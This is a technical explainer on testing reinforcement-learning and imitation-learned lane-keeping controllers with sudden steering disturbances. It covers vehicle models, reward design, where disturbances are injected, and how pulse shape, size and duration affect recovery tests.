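# Testing reinforcement-learning lane-keeping controllers with sudden steering disturbances

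## How a learned controller keeps a lane, and what a steering disturbance does

A lane-keeping controller steers a car so that it stays in its lane. In a conventional controller, engineers write the formula that turns the car's measured position into a steering angle. A learned controller instead uses a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters have been adjusted by training until the car drives well. One training method is reinforcement learning, which lets the policy steer, usually in a simulator, scores the driving, and adjusts the policy towards commands that led to higher scores. One way to test the trained policy is to turn the front wheels briefly without a command from the policy and record whether the car returns to the middle of the lane. This brief, uncommanded input is called a steering disturbance. A disturbance that lasts a short time and then ends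 is called a pulse.

A car is driving along the middle of its lane on a straight, empty road, and the policy commands almost no steering. The test software then turns the front wheels slightly to the left for a fraction of a second. When this pulse ends, the car is still close to the middle of the lane, but it now points towards the left-hand line, so it keeps moving left even after the wheels are straight. The policy commands steering to the right, which rotates the car until it is parallel with the lane again. At that moment it is farthest from the centre. More steering to the right points it back towards the centre, and a little steering to the left straightens it as it arrives. A poor policy may correct too late and let the car leave the lane, or correct too hard and make it swing from side to side.

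Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, ran a rougher version of this on a one-tenth-scale physical car. A computer replayed recorded commands that destabilized the car, then handed control to a reinforcement-learning policy. In the mildest of three cases, the car was typically moving at 3.9 m/s at the handover, pointing 16 degrees away from the lane's direction and rotating at 45 degrees per second. The policy brought it back in all 30 runs, in a median time of 0.6 seconds. This is similar to a lane-keeping test but not quite one, because the policy had not been driving before the disturbance and controlled speed as well as steering.

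### The control loop

In lane keeping, sensors or the simulator supply an observation, which is a camera image or a few numbers such as the car's distance from the lane centre. The policy turns the observation into a steering command, and a motor called the steering actuator turns the front wheels towards the commanded angle. As the car moves, its new position produces the next observation. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command affects the observation that the next command depends on.

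The cycle repeats at a fixed rate. MathWorks' *Train DQN Agent for Lane Keeping Assist*, a tutorial from the company that makes the Simulink simulation software, runs it ten times a second with a simulated car at 15 m/s, so the car travels 1.5 m between decisions. Ilie and colleagues' small car ran it a hundred times a second.

The actuator adds a delay of its own. Ilie and colleagues model it as a first-order lag:

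rate of change of wheel angle = (commanded angle − actual angle) / T

Here T is a time constant estimated from recordings of the physical car. After T seconds the wheels have made about 63% of the commanded change. A correction therefore takes effect gradually, and the wheels need time to straighten when a pulse ends.

Neither policy's observation includes the actual wheel angle. The small car could not have supplied it, because its steering motor does not report its position. If something turns the wheels, such a policy's observations reflect it only once the car begins to rotate, and by then the error has started to grow.

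### Heading error first, lateral error later

Two numbers describe where a car is in its lane and how it is angled. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal-Motion-Aware Lateral Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, define them using a line from the car's centre of gravity that meets the path it should follow at a right angle. The lateral error is the length of that line, usually with a plus or minus sign to mark the side. The heading error is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the path where the line meets it. A car exactly on the centre line with a heading error of ten degrees is in more immediate danger of leaving the lane than a car half a metre off-centre and parallel to the lane.

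The kinematic bicycle model links these errors to the steering. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. Boyali, Mita and John (2018), in *A Tutorial On Autonomous Vehicle Steering Controller Design, Simulation and Implementation*, derive its equations. On a straight lane two of them are enough:

yaw rate = v · tan(δ) / L

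sideways speed = v · sin(heading error)

The yaw rate is the speed at which the car rotates, v is its forward speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels and L is the distance between the axles. On a bend of radius R, the lane's direction turns at v / R, so the heading error changes at a rate equal to the difference between the yaw rate and v / R.

Steering does not appear in the second equation, so a steering error must first turn the car before it can move it sideways. While the wheels stay at a small fixed angle, the heading error grows in proportion to time and the lateral error in proportion to time squared, so a short pulse barely moves the car sideways while it lasts. Once the wheels are straight again, the heading error stays constant and the lateral error grows steadily until something steers the other way. Speed enters both equations, so a car going twice as fast drifts about four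 times as far in the same time after the same pulse.

The second equation also shows that the lateral error stops growing only when the heading error reaches zero. A car that has just become parallel to the lane therefore has its largest lateral error, yet a recovery criterion based on heading alone would count it as recovered. To return, the car needs a heading error of the opposite sign, which it must then correct too.

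A hard enough disturbance will take the car outside the range where the kinematic model is valid. Real tyres slip sideways a little when they produce a cornering force, and Boyali and colleagues recommend the model only for low speeds. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) treats it as valid while the sideways acceleration stays below half the friction coefficient times the acceleration of gravity. For a car with 2.8 m between its axles, travelling at 15 m/s on a road with a friction coefficient of 1, the limit is a wheel angle of only about 3.5 degrees.

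Above that, a tester needs a model with tyre forces. In the version of Li and colleagues, who designed conventional controllers with it and drove them on a Chevrolet Bolt, steering creates a slip angle at the front tyres and the slip creates a force. The force then pushes the car sideways and rotates it. The car can now slide as well as point, so the rate of change of the lateral error gains a term:

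v_x · sin(heading error) + v_y · cos(heading error)

where v_x is the speed along the car's body and v_y the speed across it. Their tyre force rises in proportion to slip, which holds only for small slip angles. At larger ones, as Ilie and colleagues explain, the force peaks and then falls as the tyre begins to slide, and returning to the lane becomes a different and harder task.

### Reinforcement learning in one worked setup

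The MathWorks tutorial uses a small controller that takes six numbers as input: the lateral error, the heading error, and the rate of change and running total over time of each. Its actions are 31 front-wheel angles, from 15 degrees left to 15 degrees right in one-degree steps. A network of about 1,500 adjustable numbers estimates how much reward the car will collect from then on if it takes each angle, and the policy picks the angle with the highest estimate. During training, it sometimes picks an angle at random instead, so that the training data include the results of other choices.

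The reward at each step is

−(10 e₁² + 5 e₂² + 2 u² + 5 ė₁² + 5 ė₂²)

where e₁ is the lateral error in metres, e₂ the heading error in radians, ė₁ and ė₂ their rates of change, and u the previous steering command. Every term is a cost, and the best possible score is zero. A training run, called an episode, ends after 15 seconds or as soon as the lateral error exceeds 1 m. The next one starts from a random position up to 0.5 m off-centre and a random heading error of up to 0.1 radians, about six degrees.

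A policy trained on this formula may return slowly after a disturbance because slow returns score well. A car that sits half a metre off-centre, parallel to the lane, receives a penalty of 2.5 per step. A car that heads back at an angle of 0.1 radians moves sideways at about 1.5 m/s and receives a penalty of over 11 per step for that motion alone. Counting only the penalties for position and sideways speed, a return from half a metre at a steady 0.4 m/s incurs about half the total penalty of one at 1.5 m/s. A tester who times the return is therefore partly measuring the effect of the reward formula.

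The formula has no separate penalty for leaving the lane, and penalties stop when the episode ends. A car close to the 1 m limit and moving outwards may therefore lose less reward by crossing the limit than by turning back. Ilie and colleagues trained specifically for recovery and avoided this problem by giving 100 points for reaching the recovered state and deducting 50 for leaving the lane and 0.01 for each step. The step penalties total only about 20 points over the longest episode they allowed, 2,048 steps, so even a slow attempt at recovery loses fewer points than leaving the lane.

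To demonstrate the trained policy, MathWorks started the car 0.4 m off-centre with a heading error of 0.2 radians, twice the largest initial angle used in training. The car was following the centre line after about 2.5 seconds. This offset-start test is useful for checking recovery from a bad position, but it doesn't include a steering pulse or the rotation and turned wheels that a pulse leaves behind.

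Other setups follow the same principle with different observations and rewards. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that lane-keeping controllers observed either the car's true position and angle in the lane or a front camera image, and that the reward almost always included the distance from the centre line. Recent work still fits that description. In *CRLLK*, Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a camera-based policy for a small Duckietown robot. They rewarded forward distance and penalised lane deviation and collisions, with weights that the training procedure adjusted. In simulation with continuous steering, the policy deviated by about 3 cm on average, against 10 cm for a policy trained on a fixed reward. These are good results for undisturbed driving, but they don't show how either policy would respond to a sudden steering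 disturbance.

### Why smooth driving says little about recovery

As a policy gets better at keeping the car near the centre of the lane, it produces training data with fewer large deviations. A neural network can produce poor outputs for inputs unlike its training data, but an undisturbed test drive does not expose this weakness because the car stays near the centre. Two policies can follow a lane equally well for an hour and still behave quite differently when the car is half a metre from the centre and pointing at the verge.

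Researchers have studied this most in imitation learning, the other main way to train a driving policy, which uses no reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, training adjusts the network until its commands match those in recordings of a competent driver. Chitta, Packer and colleagues, in *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, call it the dominant approach for autonomous vehicles. The recordings contain only situations that a good driver got into. Once the network steers for itself, its small mistakes carry the car into slightly different situations, where the network makes larger mistakes. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, cites the standard bound, under which the extra error can grow with the square of the number of decisions. At 20 decisions a second, one minute of driving contains 1,200 decisions. This bound is a worst case, and real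 policies often do much better.

An early remedy was to put disturbances into the training data. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) added noise to the expert's controls during recording, then trained the network on the expert's corrections but not on the noise. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) showed that judging a policy on recorded data can be misleading. A model trained without perturbed examples made fewer errors on recordings than the full model, but it drove much worse once it controlled the car and tended to veer off.

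Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, found the same split at comma.ai, the company behind the driver-assistance system openpilot. They ran 24 simulated tests of whether the car would settle into a good lane position after starting slightly offset. A policy trained only on recordings of human driving passed 5, while two policies trained on their own simulated driving passed all 24. Yet the policy trained only on recordings had the lowest error on recorded human driving, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. *Lao Siji* (2026) later describes further training of openpilot's driving model on 70,000 images from viewpoints up to 1 m to the side and a few degrees off, and on corrections to the model's own driving.

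The two successful policies of Goff and colleagues still count as imitation learning. They drove for themselves in the simulator, but they were trained without a reward, on targets from a model of human driving. How well a policy recovers probably depends more on which situations its training included than on what it copies or maximises.

A policy can recover even if its training lacked recovery examples. Kieto trained an imitation-learned policy on drives that started offset by at most 0.25 m and 3 degrees, and later saw it leave the lane, or even the road, then steer back and continue. Kieto did not measure how often this happened, but proposes measuring it with tests that start at offsets of up to 3 m and 30 degrees.

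Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because the policy trains on its own driving, including its mistakes, but this only helps within the range of positions the car reaches in training. In the MathWorks setup, every episode stops at a lateral error of 1 m, so a disturbance that pushes the car to 1.2 m puts it outside that range. El Sallab, Abdou and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist*, compared rules for ending episodes in the racing simulator TORCS. Under one rule, the car could leave the track, receive a penalty and keep driving. Under another, leaving the track ended the episode, and they expected a car trained that way to stay on the track in testing as well. That expectation is sensible for undisturbed driving, but the rule is a handicap after a strong disturbance because training includes no examples of driving back onto the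 track.

Large errors can still be rare in the training data, even inside the limit. Peng, Liang and colleagues (2025), also working in TORCS, describe unbalanced training samples as a common problem in *Adaptive enhancements of autonomous lane keeping via advanced PER-TD3 framework*. Their method stores past experience and reuses a sample more often when the network's estimate of its value was badly wrong. They expect this to help most when the car strays from its lane. The method makes better use of rare samples, but it cannot supply samples from places the car never went.

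Evidence from simpler control tasks suggests that the gap can be wide. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) describes tests on simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which a reinforcement-learned policy took over partway through a different policy's successful run. Many standard training methods produced unexpectedly high failure rates, even though nothing had pushed or damaged the body and the other policy had been doing well from the same position.

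Starting training episodes from worse positions is a less reliable way to improve recovery than it might seem. Ilie and colleagues trained a policy in simulation from deliberately unstable starts and tested it on 294 starting states, many far more extreme than those in training. It recovered from 94. A policy trained on a wider range of starts recovered from 87, and one whose range was widened in stages recovered from 92. The best result, 109, came from a policy that had first learned to race, which gave it practice at sliding and regaining grip. These tests involved sliding tyres and were much more violent than an ordinary lane-keeping disturbance, so the ranking may not carry over to gentler ones. They do show that the starting positions used in training are a poor guide to how well a policy will recover.

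## Choosing where the disturbance enters

A steering disturbance can enter a lane-keeping system at several points between the sensors and the road. The point the tester chooses, called the injection point, determines which parts of the system can weaken or correct the disturbance. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) tested reinforcement-learned policies on a simulated cart that balances a pole and on a simulated quadrotor. The tests altered the policy's observations, altered its actions or applied an external force to the machine. Tests on a car need to distinguish more injection points, because the steering command usually passes through limits, filters and a motor controller before the wheels turn.

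### The observation

The tester can leave the steering alone and falsify what the policy observes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write this as

observation = true state + ε

where ε is the error. The policy chooses its command from the false observation, but the car moves from its true position. If the tester adds 0.3 m to the lateral error for half a second, a policy in the middle of the lane steers away from the middle to correct an error that does not exist. A dirty camera, a misread lane line or tampering with sensor data could have this effect.

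Giving the policy false readings does not reproduce uncommanded steering, because the policy itself steers the car off course. A policy that reacts sluggishly will barely move the car and will look robust, but the same sluggishness would be a weakness if something else turned the wheels. On the cart-pole task, false readings that lasted only two time steps had little effect, even when they were very large.

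*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test of this kind on reinforcement-learned driving policies, using random errors of size 0.05 to simulate sensor faults. The policy trained with the study's own method changed its action by at most 0.15, while a rival policy's action sometimes changed by more than 0.2. These figures measure how sensitive the commands were to the errors, not whether a car would stay in its lane.

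### The policy's output

At the policy's output, the disturbance can take two forms. An additive disturbance leaves the policy connected:

applied command = policy's command + d(t)

where d(t) is the disturbance, which is zero outside the pulse. An override disconnects the policy for a set time:

applied command = u_d(t) from t₀ to t₀ + D, and the policy's command at all other times

where u_d is the tester's command, t₀ the start and D the duration.

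During an additive pulse of 3 degrees to the left, a policy can cancel the disturbance by commanding 3 degrees to the right, so the test covers both its reaction during the pulse and its recovery afterwards. During an override, the policy's corrections have no effect. If two identical cars start in the same state, the same override takes both to the same position and angle, which makes their recoveries easier to compare. However, an override can still affect a controller's inputs after it ends. The MathWorks policy receives running totals of its errors, which keep growing while the policy is unable to correct the errors, so it may steer back too hard afterwards.

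Xu and colleagues list actuator noise, limited power and actuator failure as reasons a machine may not carry out a command exactly. An additive disturbance resembles noise or a misaligned steering sensor, while an override resembles a stuck actuator or an attacker who replaces the steering messages. Both forms leave out the physical side of these faults, because the actuator in the test still works perfectly and carries out the wrong command.

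*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes an early tool for such tests. The tool could corrupt the commands that an imitation-learned driver sent to a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It could also pause the driver's output and replay old commands, in effect overriding the driver with commands that were right a moment earlier.

In *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL*, Lemmel, Resch and colleagues (2026) used the additive form on a one-tenth-scale car that followed a line on the floor. The car's policy had first learned by imitation and kept learning by reinforcement as it drove. They added a constant 0.1 radians, about 19% of the steering range, to its commands. In one run, the reward per lap fell from 1,901 to −4,854 on the first full lap with the shift, and the best later lap scored −1,708. Because the shift never ended, this experiment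 tested whether the policy could adapt to permanently misaligned steering, whereas a pulse ends before a policy can relearn anything.

Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, trained reinforcement-learned lane keepers with a form that lies between additive and override:

applied command = (1 − α) · policy's command + α · adversary's command

The adversary is a second network trained to make the driving worse, and α sets its share of the steering command. At α = 0 there is no disturbance, and at α = 1 the adversary's command fully replaces the policy's. If both commands are within the allowed steering range, their mixture is too.

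The effect of an additive pulse also depends on what the policy outputs. *Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with MPC-PID Demonstration* (Wu, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a lane controller built for CARLA, one that commands a steering angle and one that commands how fast that angle changes. The wheels straighten by themselves after a pulse on a commanded angle, but after a pulse on a commanded rate they stay turned until the policy turns them back.

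### The command after limits and filters

Many steering systems restrict the policy's command. A clip caps the steering angle, and a rate limit caps how fast the command can change. If the tester injects the disturbance before these limits, the limits may remove most of it.

Wu and colleagues measure steering on a scale from −1 to 1. Their rate version can change it by at most 1.5708 per second and updates every 0.05 seconds, so each step changes the steering by at most 0.08. Suppose a separate rate limit of this size comes after the injection point. The policy commands zero throughout, and the tester adds 0.5 for a tenth of a second:

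| Time (seconds) | Command with the pulse added | Command after the rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

For small angles, the change in the car's heading is proportional to the steering angle multiplied by how long it is held. The tester intended a product of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, but the car received about 0.016, less than a third of that.

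Clipping matters most in bends. Suppose the policy is holding 12 degrees to the right and the software clips commands at 15 degrees. If the tester adds 10 degrees to the right, only 3 take effect, whereas the same disturbance to the left takes effect in full. The car would then appear to cope better with disturbances towards the inside of the bend. The actuator's lag is less of a problem, because it spreads a pulse over a longer time without reducing the total change in heading.

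Road cars can have strict steering limits. Under openpilot's limits, maximum steering takes 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 m sideways, according to comma.ai's documentation page *Safety*. A simulator may lack such limits, so a simulated test may include disturbances that the physical system would have blocked. When Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested openpilot in simulation for *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, the checks that normally block unsafe commands in its interface hardware were unavailable, so they rebuilt the checks in software.

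A tester who injects the disturbance after the limits and filters knows what command reaches the actuator. The disturbance can then represent a fault in the steering motor's electronics, or an attacker whose messages bypass the checks. The test does not include the protection that the limits give against faults further upstream.

### When later rules replace the command

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) report CARLA experiments in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* in which later stages of the driving system removed the disturbance entirely. They tested complete driving systems from a public competition, including two imitation-learned ones called TCP and NEAT. In both, a network predicts points for the car to drive through, and software turns these points into an aim angle. A PID controller, a conventional formula based on the error, its running total and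 its rate of change, then turns the angle into a steering command. A GPS-based rule steers the car towards the next target on the route if the predicted points lead too far from it.

Wong and colleagues first placed printed patterns in the simulated scene to mislead the networks. The aim angle changed, but the steering did not follow it. They then bypassed the network and fixed the aim at a constant left turn, but the car stayed in its lane because the GPS rule supplied the steering. The PID controller passed on the forced aim only when they switched the rule off, and the car then committed a lane infraction. According to their analysis, the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at 30% or more of the locations in the simulated town.

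Someone who saw only the car's path might have credited the network with an excellent recovery, although the network had contributed nothing. Recording the wheel angle too would reveal the mistake. It also helps to apply the pulse once while holding the policy's command at its last value. If the car hardly deviates in that run, either the disturbance is too weak or something downstream is removing it.

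Braking can also mask a steering failure. When Chen and colleagues falsified the desired curvature output by openpilot's network, with all safety measures off, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in every run. Automatic emergency braking with its own sensor prevented 41% of these accidents, because the car was closing on a vehicle ahead and the brakes stopped it before it left the lane. A recovery criterion that checks only for lane departure would count those runs as successes.

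### Torque at the wheels or steering column

A torque on the steering column or the wheels can simulate a passenger grabbing the steering wheel, a rut dragging the front tyres sideways or an assist motor turning without a command. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System* (Becker, Nasser and colleagues, 2018), written for the US road-safety regulator, calls the resulting hazard "unintended vehicle lateral motion/unintended yaw". Its safety requirements cover the steering sensor, control module, assist motor, mechanical parts and communications, so the same hazard can have many causes.

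The difficulty with this injection point is that most automated steering has a low-level loop that measures the wheel angle and drives the motor until the angle matches the command. This loop works against the tester. In the first-order model that Ilie and colleagues use for their actuator, a push that would turn the wheels at w degrees per second on its own adds one term:

rate of change of wheel angle = (commanded angle − actual angle) / T + w

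With a commanded angle of zero, the wheels stop turning when they reach an angle of w · T. If T is 0.1 seconds, a push of 20 degrees per second moves them by only 2 degrees. When the push ends, the loop straightens the wheels without the policy. A stiffer loop leaves the policy even less to correct, so the same policy can get different results on two cars whose loops differ in stiffness.

Many such loops also act on a running total of the error, so the motor opposes the push more strongly the longer it lasts. When the push stops, the motor can briefly turn the wheels the other way. A tester who needs an exact wheel angle should therefore change the loop's commanded angle. Pushing against the loop suits a test of the whole car better, but the size of the disturbance at the wheels is uncertain until someone measures it.

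Applying the disturbance by hand at the steering wheel raises a separate problem, because the car may be designed to yield to the driver. An older text of UN Regulation 79, available on EUR-Lex, lets the driver override steering assistance at any time by deliberate action. An amendment from UNECE, the UN commission behind the regulation, limits the effort needed to override an emergency steering function to 50 newtons. If the system yields as designed, the test does not measure how well the policy recovers.

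### A force from outside the car

A gust or a knock from another vehicle moves the car without turning its steering, so the policy keeps control of the wheels and the test leaves out the steering fault. The car also moves differently than it would after a steering disturbance, because a push through the centre of gravity moves it sideways at once and may hardly rotate it. A kick plate, which is set into the road and jerks sideways under the wheels, is more violent. Ilie and colleagues cite a study that used a virtual kick plate to make a simulated car lose control.

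The way the simulator models the force matters as well. *Avoidance of an unexpected obstacle without reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a test of conventional controllers with a disturbance meant to resemble a crosswind:

sideways speed = v · (1 + p) · sin(heading angle)

where p changes in steps and takes random values between −0.5 and 0.5. The controllers still followed their paths well. But p only multiplies sideways motion that the car already has, so it has no effect on a car that is pointing straight along the road. A real crosswind pushes that car too. For a lane-keeping test, it would be better to add a sideways speed, or to use a tyre model and apply a force.

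### Starting from a disturbed position

An offset-start test, like the one in the MathWorks tutorial, has no injection point. For the imitation-learned driver described earlier, Kieto proposes a formula for placing the car. At a lane point (x₀, y₀) where the lane has direction ψ₀, a lateral offset Δy and a heading offset Δψ give

x = x₀ − Δy · sin ψ₀

y = y₀ + Δy · cos ψ₀

ψ = ψ₀ + Δψ

Kieto's six lateral offsets and five heading offsets combine to give 30 starting positions at each lane point. These starts are easy to repeat and need no access to the steering. However, a short steering pulse is unlikely to produce some of them, such as one where the car is 3 m to the left of the centre but already points 30 degrees back towards it.

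The starting state can also include motion. Ilie and colleagues simulated 294 starts by combining seven yaw rates, three heading errors, two speeds and seven sideslip angles (the angle between where the car points and where it is going). This restores the rotation that a plain offset leaves out, but the policy's inputs still contain no record of the disturbance. Kieto's policy receives the last five sets of sensor data, and after a reset the software fills all five places with copies of the first set, so the test begins with a history that a moving car would never produce.

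### What the policy can observe of the disturbance

If a policy observes its previous command as well as the car's motion, what it can detect depends on where the software records that command. A command recorded after the injection point includes the disturbance, while one recorded before it may indicate straight-ahead steering even though the car is turning.

The rate version of Wu and colleagues' controller receives the current steering angle as an extra input. If that angle is measured, a disturbance at the wheels appears in the next observation, 0.05 seconds later, but not if the software calculates the angle by adding up the policy's commands. One of Aghdasian and colleagues' policies receives lateral error, heading and speed, but not its previous command. It has a memory of earlier observations, so in principle it could learn to recognise that the car has turned further than its commands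 would produce.

Giving a controller its recent steering values may not always help it handle a disturbance. For comparison with openpilot's other safety measures, Chen and colleagues trained a network on fault-free driving, with the steering values of the previous 20 control cycles (0.2 seconds) among its inputs. In ordinary driving each command closely resembles the one before, so a network trained this way may learn to continue the recent steering. If its inputs then include a disturbance, it could keep turning the wrong way. Two policies with the same listed inputs can therefore respond differently if one records the previous command before the disturbance is added and the other records it after.

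### Four settings that describe a test

Chen and colleagues define each injected fault by its target variable, error size, trigger condition and duration. The same settings can describe any steering disturbance, provided that the target includes both the injection point and whether the disturbance is additive or an override.

Their description of their own lane-keeping fault is incomplete. They give its size as 3% of curvature, which would be zero on a straight road if it means 3% of the current value. They also equate it to a steering adjustment of up to 10 degrees, but 10 degrees at the steering wheel is less than one degree at the front wheels in most cars. Their list of faults gives no duration, although this one presumably lasted while the car was on the marked patch of road. The last row below is an invented example of a complete description.

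| Test | Target | Size | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, openpilot in simulation | Curvature requested by the network | 3% | Car drives over a patch of road | Not listed |
| Lemmel and colleagues, small physical car | Policy's steering output, additive | 0.1 radians | 100 seconds of driving | Rest of the run |
| Glossop and colleagues, simulated cart-pole | Force on the cart, additive | Several levels, in newtons | Two steps into the run | Two steps |
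| Example for lane keeping | Front-wheel angle command after all limits, override | 3 degrees left | 5 seconds after the car settles in the lane centre | 0.3 seconds |

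## Choosing the shape, size and length of the disturbance

A steering override of 3 degrees for 0.3 seconds, as in the table above, is a moderate disturbance at 50 km/h. At 100 km/h, the kinematic model predicts that the same pulse would accelerate a typical car sideways at about 15 m/s², more than its tyres can provide on a dry road. A tester therefore has to consider the car's speed when choosing the size and length of a disturbance. The shape matters too, because a policy that copes well with continual small errors can still cope badly with one sudden push.

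### Pulses, steps and noise

A rectangular pulse jumps to a fixed steering angle, stays there and jumps back. Its angle and length describe it completely, which makes it easy to program and repeat. Physical steering can only approximate it, because the wheels need time to turn. In its tests of how cars respond to steering, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1988) suggested turning the steering wheel at 200 to 500 degrees per second for a sudden input. If turning the steering wheel by 15 degrees turns the front wheels by 1 degree, the front wheels take 0.03 to 0.075 seconds to turn 1 degree at those speeds.

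A triangular pulse rises steadily to a peak and falls back at the same rate. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, added one to the steering of an expert driver in CARLA:

s(t) = σ · γ · max(0, 1 − |2(t − t₀)/D − 1|)

Here t₀ is the start, D the duration, σ the direction (+1 or −1) and γ the intensity. The disturbance is zero at t₀, peaks at height γ after half the duration and returns to zero after D. The intensity was fixed at 0.15, the direction was picked at random and D was drawn from between 0.5 and 2 seconds. A new pulse started with probability 0.1 in each second of driving. These settings would disturb about an eighth of the driving time, but the paper gives 20%, so anyone copying them should check which figure they want.

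These pulses were used to collect training data for an imitation-learned driver, not to test one. The expert was a conventional program with access to the simulator's map, and the network learned only from the expert's corrections. The pulses had gentle slopes to imitate the gradual drift of a poorly trained controller. A 2-second pulse takes one second to reach peak steering, which is too gradual to be a sudden disturbance.

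The triangular pulse in the 1988 ISO standard is closer to what a recovery test needs. It lasts 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and the steering wheel is then held in its neutral position for 3 to 5 seconds so that the car's response can be measured without a driver's corrections. In a recovery test, the policy would instead take over when the pulse ends.

A triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same peak and length, so it changes the car's heading half as much. If the tester doubles the triangle's peak, the kinematic model predicts the same final heading error and lateral error for both shapes. The triangle then needs twice the peak force from the tyres, but it avoids the sudden jumps that a rate limit would cut off. A raised cosine has the same area as a triangle and no corners:

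d(t) = (A/2) · (1 + cos(2π(t − t_p)/D)), for D/2 either side of the midpoint t_p

where A is the peak. *Parsimonious disturbance-aware minimum-time planning with parametric uncertainty* (2026) describes tests with pulses of this shape, 0.1 seconds long, on a simulated race car under a conventional controller. They were pulses of force and turning moment on the car, but the same shape works for steering.

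A step begins like a rectangular pulse but never ends. It works only as an additive disturbance, since a permanent override would leave the policy no chance to recover. A step resembles misaligned steering, and the policy must cancel it with a constant command. Suppose a policy responds to each metre of lateral error with 2 degrees of steering and keeps no running total of its errors. A constant disturbance of 0.5 degrees will then hold the car 0.25 m off-centre on a straight road. A pulse would not reveal this weakness, because the car could return to the centre afterwards.

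Random noise adds a new, unpredictable disturbance at every control step. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* used noise on the observations to represent sensor errors, and also because noise requires no knowledge of the policy. Noise on the steering is a weak test of recovery because most of it cancels out. Over 0.3 seconds, noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree typically changes the heading 41% as much as a constant 1-degree pulse if the controller runs 20 times a second, and only 18% as much if it runs 100 times a second. The same noise setting is therefore milder on a faster controller, so a test report needs to give the control rate.

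Random commands weaken an override in the same way. *LeCompass* (2026) describes tests on simulated robot tasks in which 15 random actions replaced a learned controller's own while it continued to observe. On a car, 15 random steering commands would typically change the heading only about 15% as much as 15 full-lock commands in one direction.

On the simulated cart-pole, Glossop and colleagues compared several disturbance shapes on four reinforcement-learned policies. They expected an impulse lasting two time steps to be easier to handle than a step, because the policy would not have to adapt to a lasting change. But when the disturbance acted on the cart or pole, performance dropped just as sharply under the impulse. The ranking of the policies also depended on the shape, so testing only with noise can lead to choosing a policy that handles sudden pushes badly. A policy trained against a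 group of adversaries did best, by a small margin, under random noise on the actions, but under impulses on the actions it failed at smaller sizes than the other three.

### A worked example

The equations of the kinematic model give simple estimates for a rectangular pulse that starts with the car centred and parallel on a straight lane:

heading change ≈ v · δ · D / L

sideways shift during the pulse ≈ v² · δ · D² / (2L)

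with the wheel angle δ in radians. The first formula is the yaw rate multiplied by the duration. The second follows because the average heading error during the pulse is half the final one. Both assume that the tyres do not slip, that the wheels reach their angle and straighten again without delay, and that the policy does not counteract the pulse.

A disturbance might turn the road wheels of a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase by 1 degree for 0.3 seconds. If the car is 1.8 m wide and centred in a 3.5 m lane, there is 0.85 m between each side of the car and the lane line.

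| Speed | Sideways acceleration during the pulse | Heading change | Shift during the pulse | Time from the end of the pulse to the line, if uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.2 m/s² | 0.6° | 0.01 m | 14 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.2 m/s² | 1.5° | 0.06 m | 2.1 s |
| 100 km/h | 5.0 m/s² | 3.1° | 0.22 m | 0.4 s |

From the first row to the last, the car's speed and heading change both rise by a factor of 5, so its sideways speed after the pulse rises by a factor of 25, from 0.06 to 1.5 m/s. The time to the line falls by an even larger factor because the fast car has already covered a quarter of the distance to the line by the end of the pulse. The fast car's front corner reaches the line slightly sooner than the table shows because the car is at an angle.

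At 20 km/h, the disturbance barely tests the controller, because the small corrections of ordinary driving would remove a heading error of 0.6 degrees long before the car reached the lane line. At 100 km/h, a policy that acts ten times a second can make about four decisions before the car starts to leave its lane.

Size and length are only partly interchangeable. Half a degree for 0.6 seconds changes the heading as much as 1 degree for 0.3 seconds, but at 100 km/h it shifts the car 0.45 m during the pulse, twice as far as the shorter pulse does. If the disturbance is additive, the longer pulse also gives the policy more time to counteract it. With very short pulses, the actuator's lag limits how far the wheels turn. If its time constant is 0.1 seconds, the wheels reach 95% of the commanded angle during a 0.3-second rectangular pulse but only 39% during one of 0.05 seconds. For pulses shorter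 than about 0.05 seconds, a rectangle and a triangle of equal area have nearly the same effect.

### Where the simple model fails

Doubling the pulse to 2 degrees at 100 km/h doubles the predicted sideways acceleration to about 10 m/s². The US rule for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a car from skidding, specifies a dry test surface with a peak friction coefficient of 0.9. On that surface, tyres can accelerate a car sideways at no more than about 8.8 m/s², so the car could not reach the acceleration predicted for 2 degrees. Even the 1-degree pulse at 100 km/h slightly exceeds half the available grip, the limit given earlier for the kinematic model, so the last row of the table is only a rough estimate.

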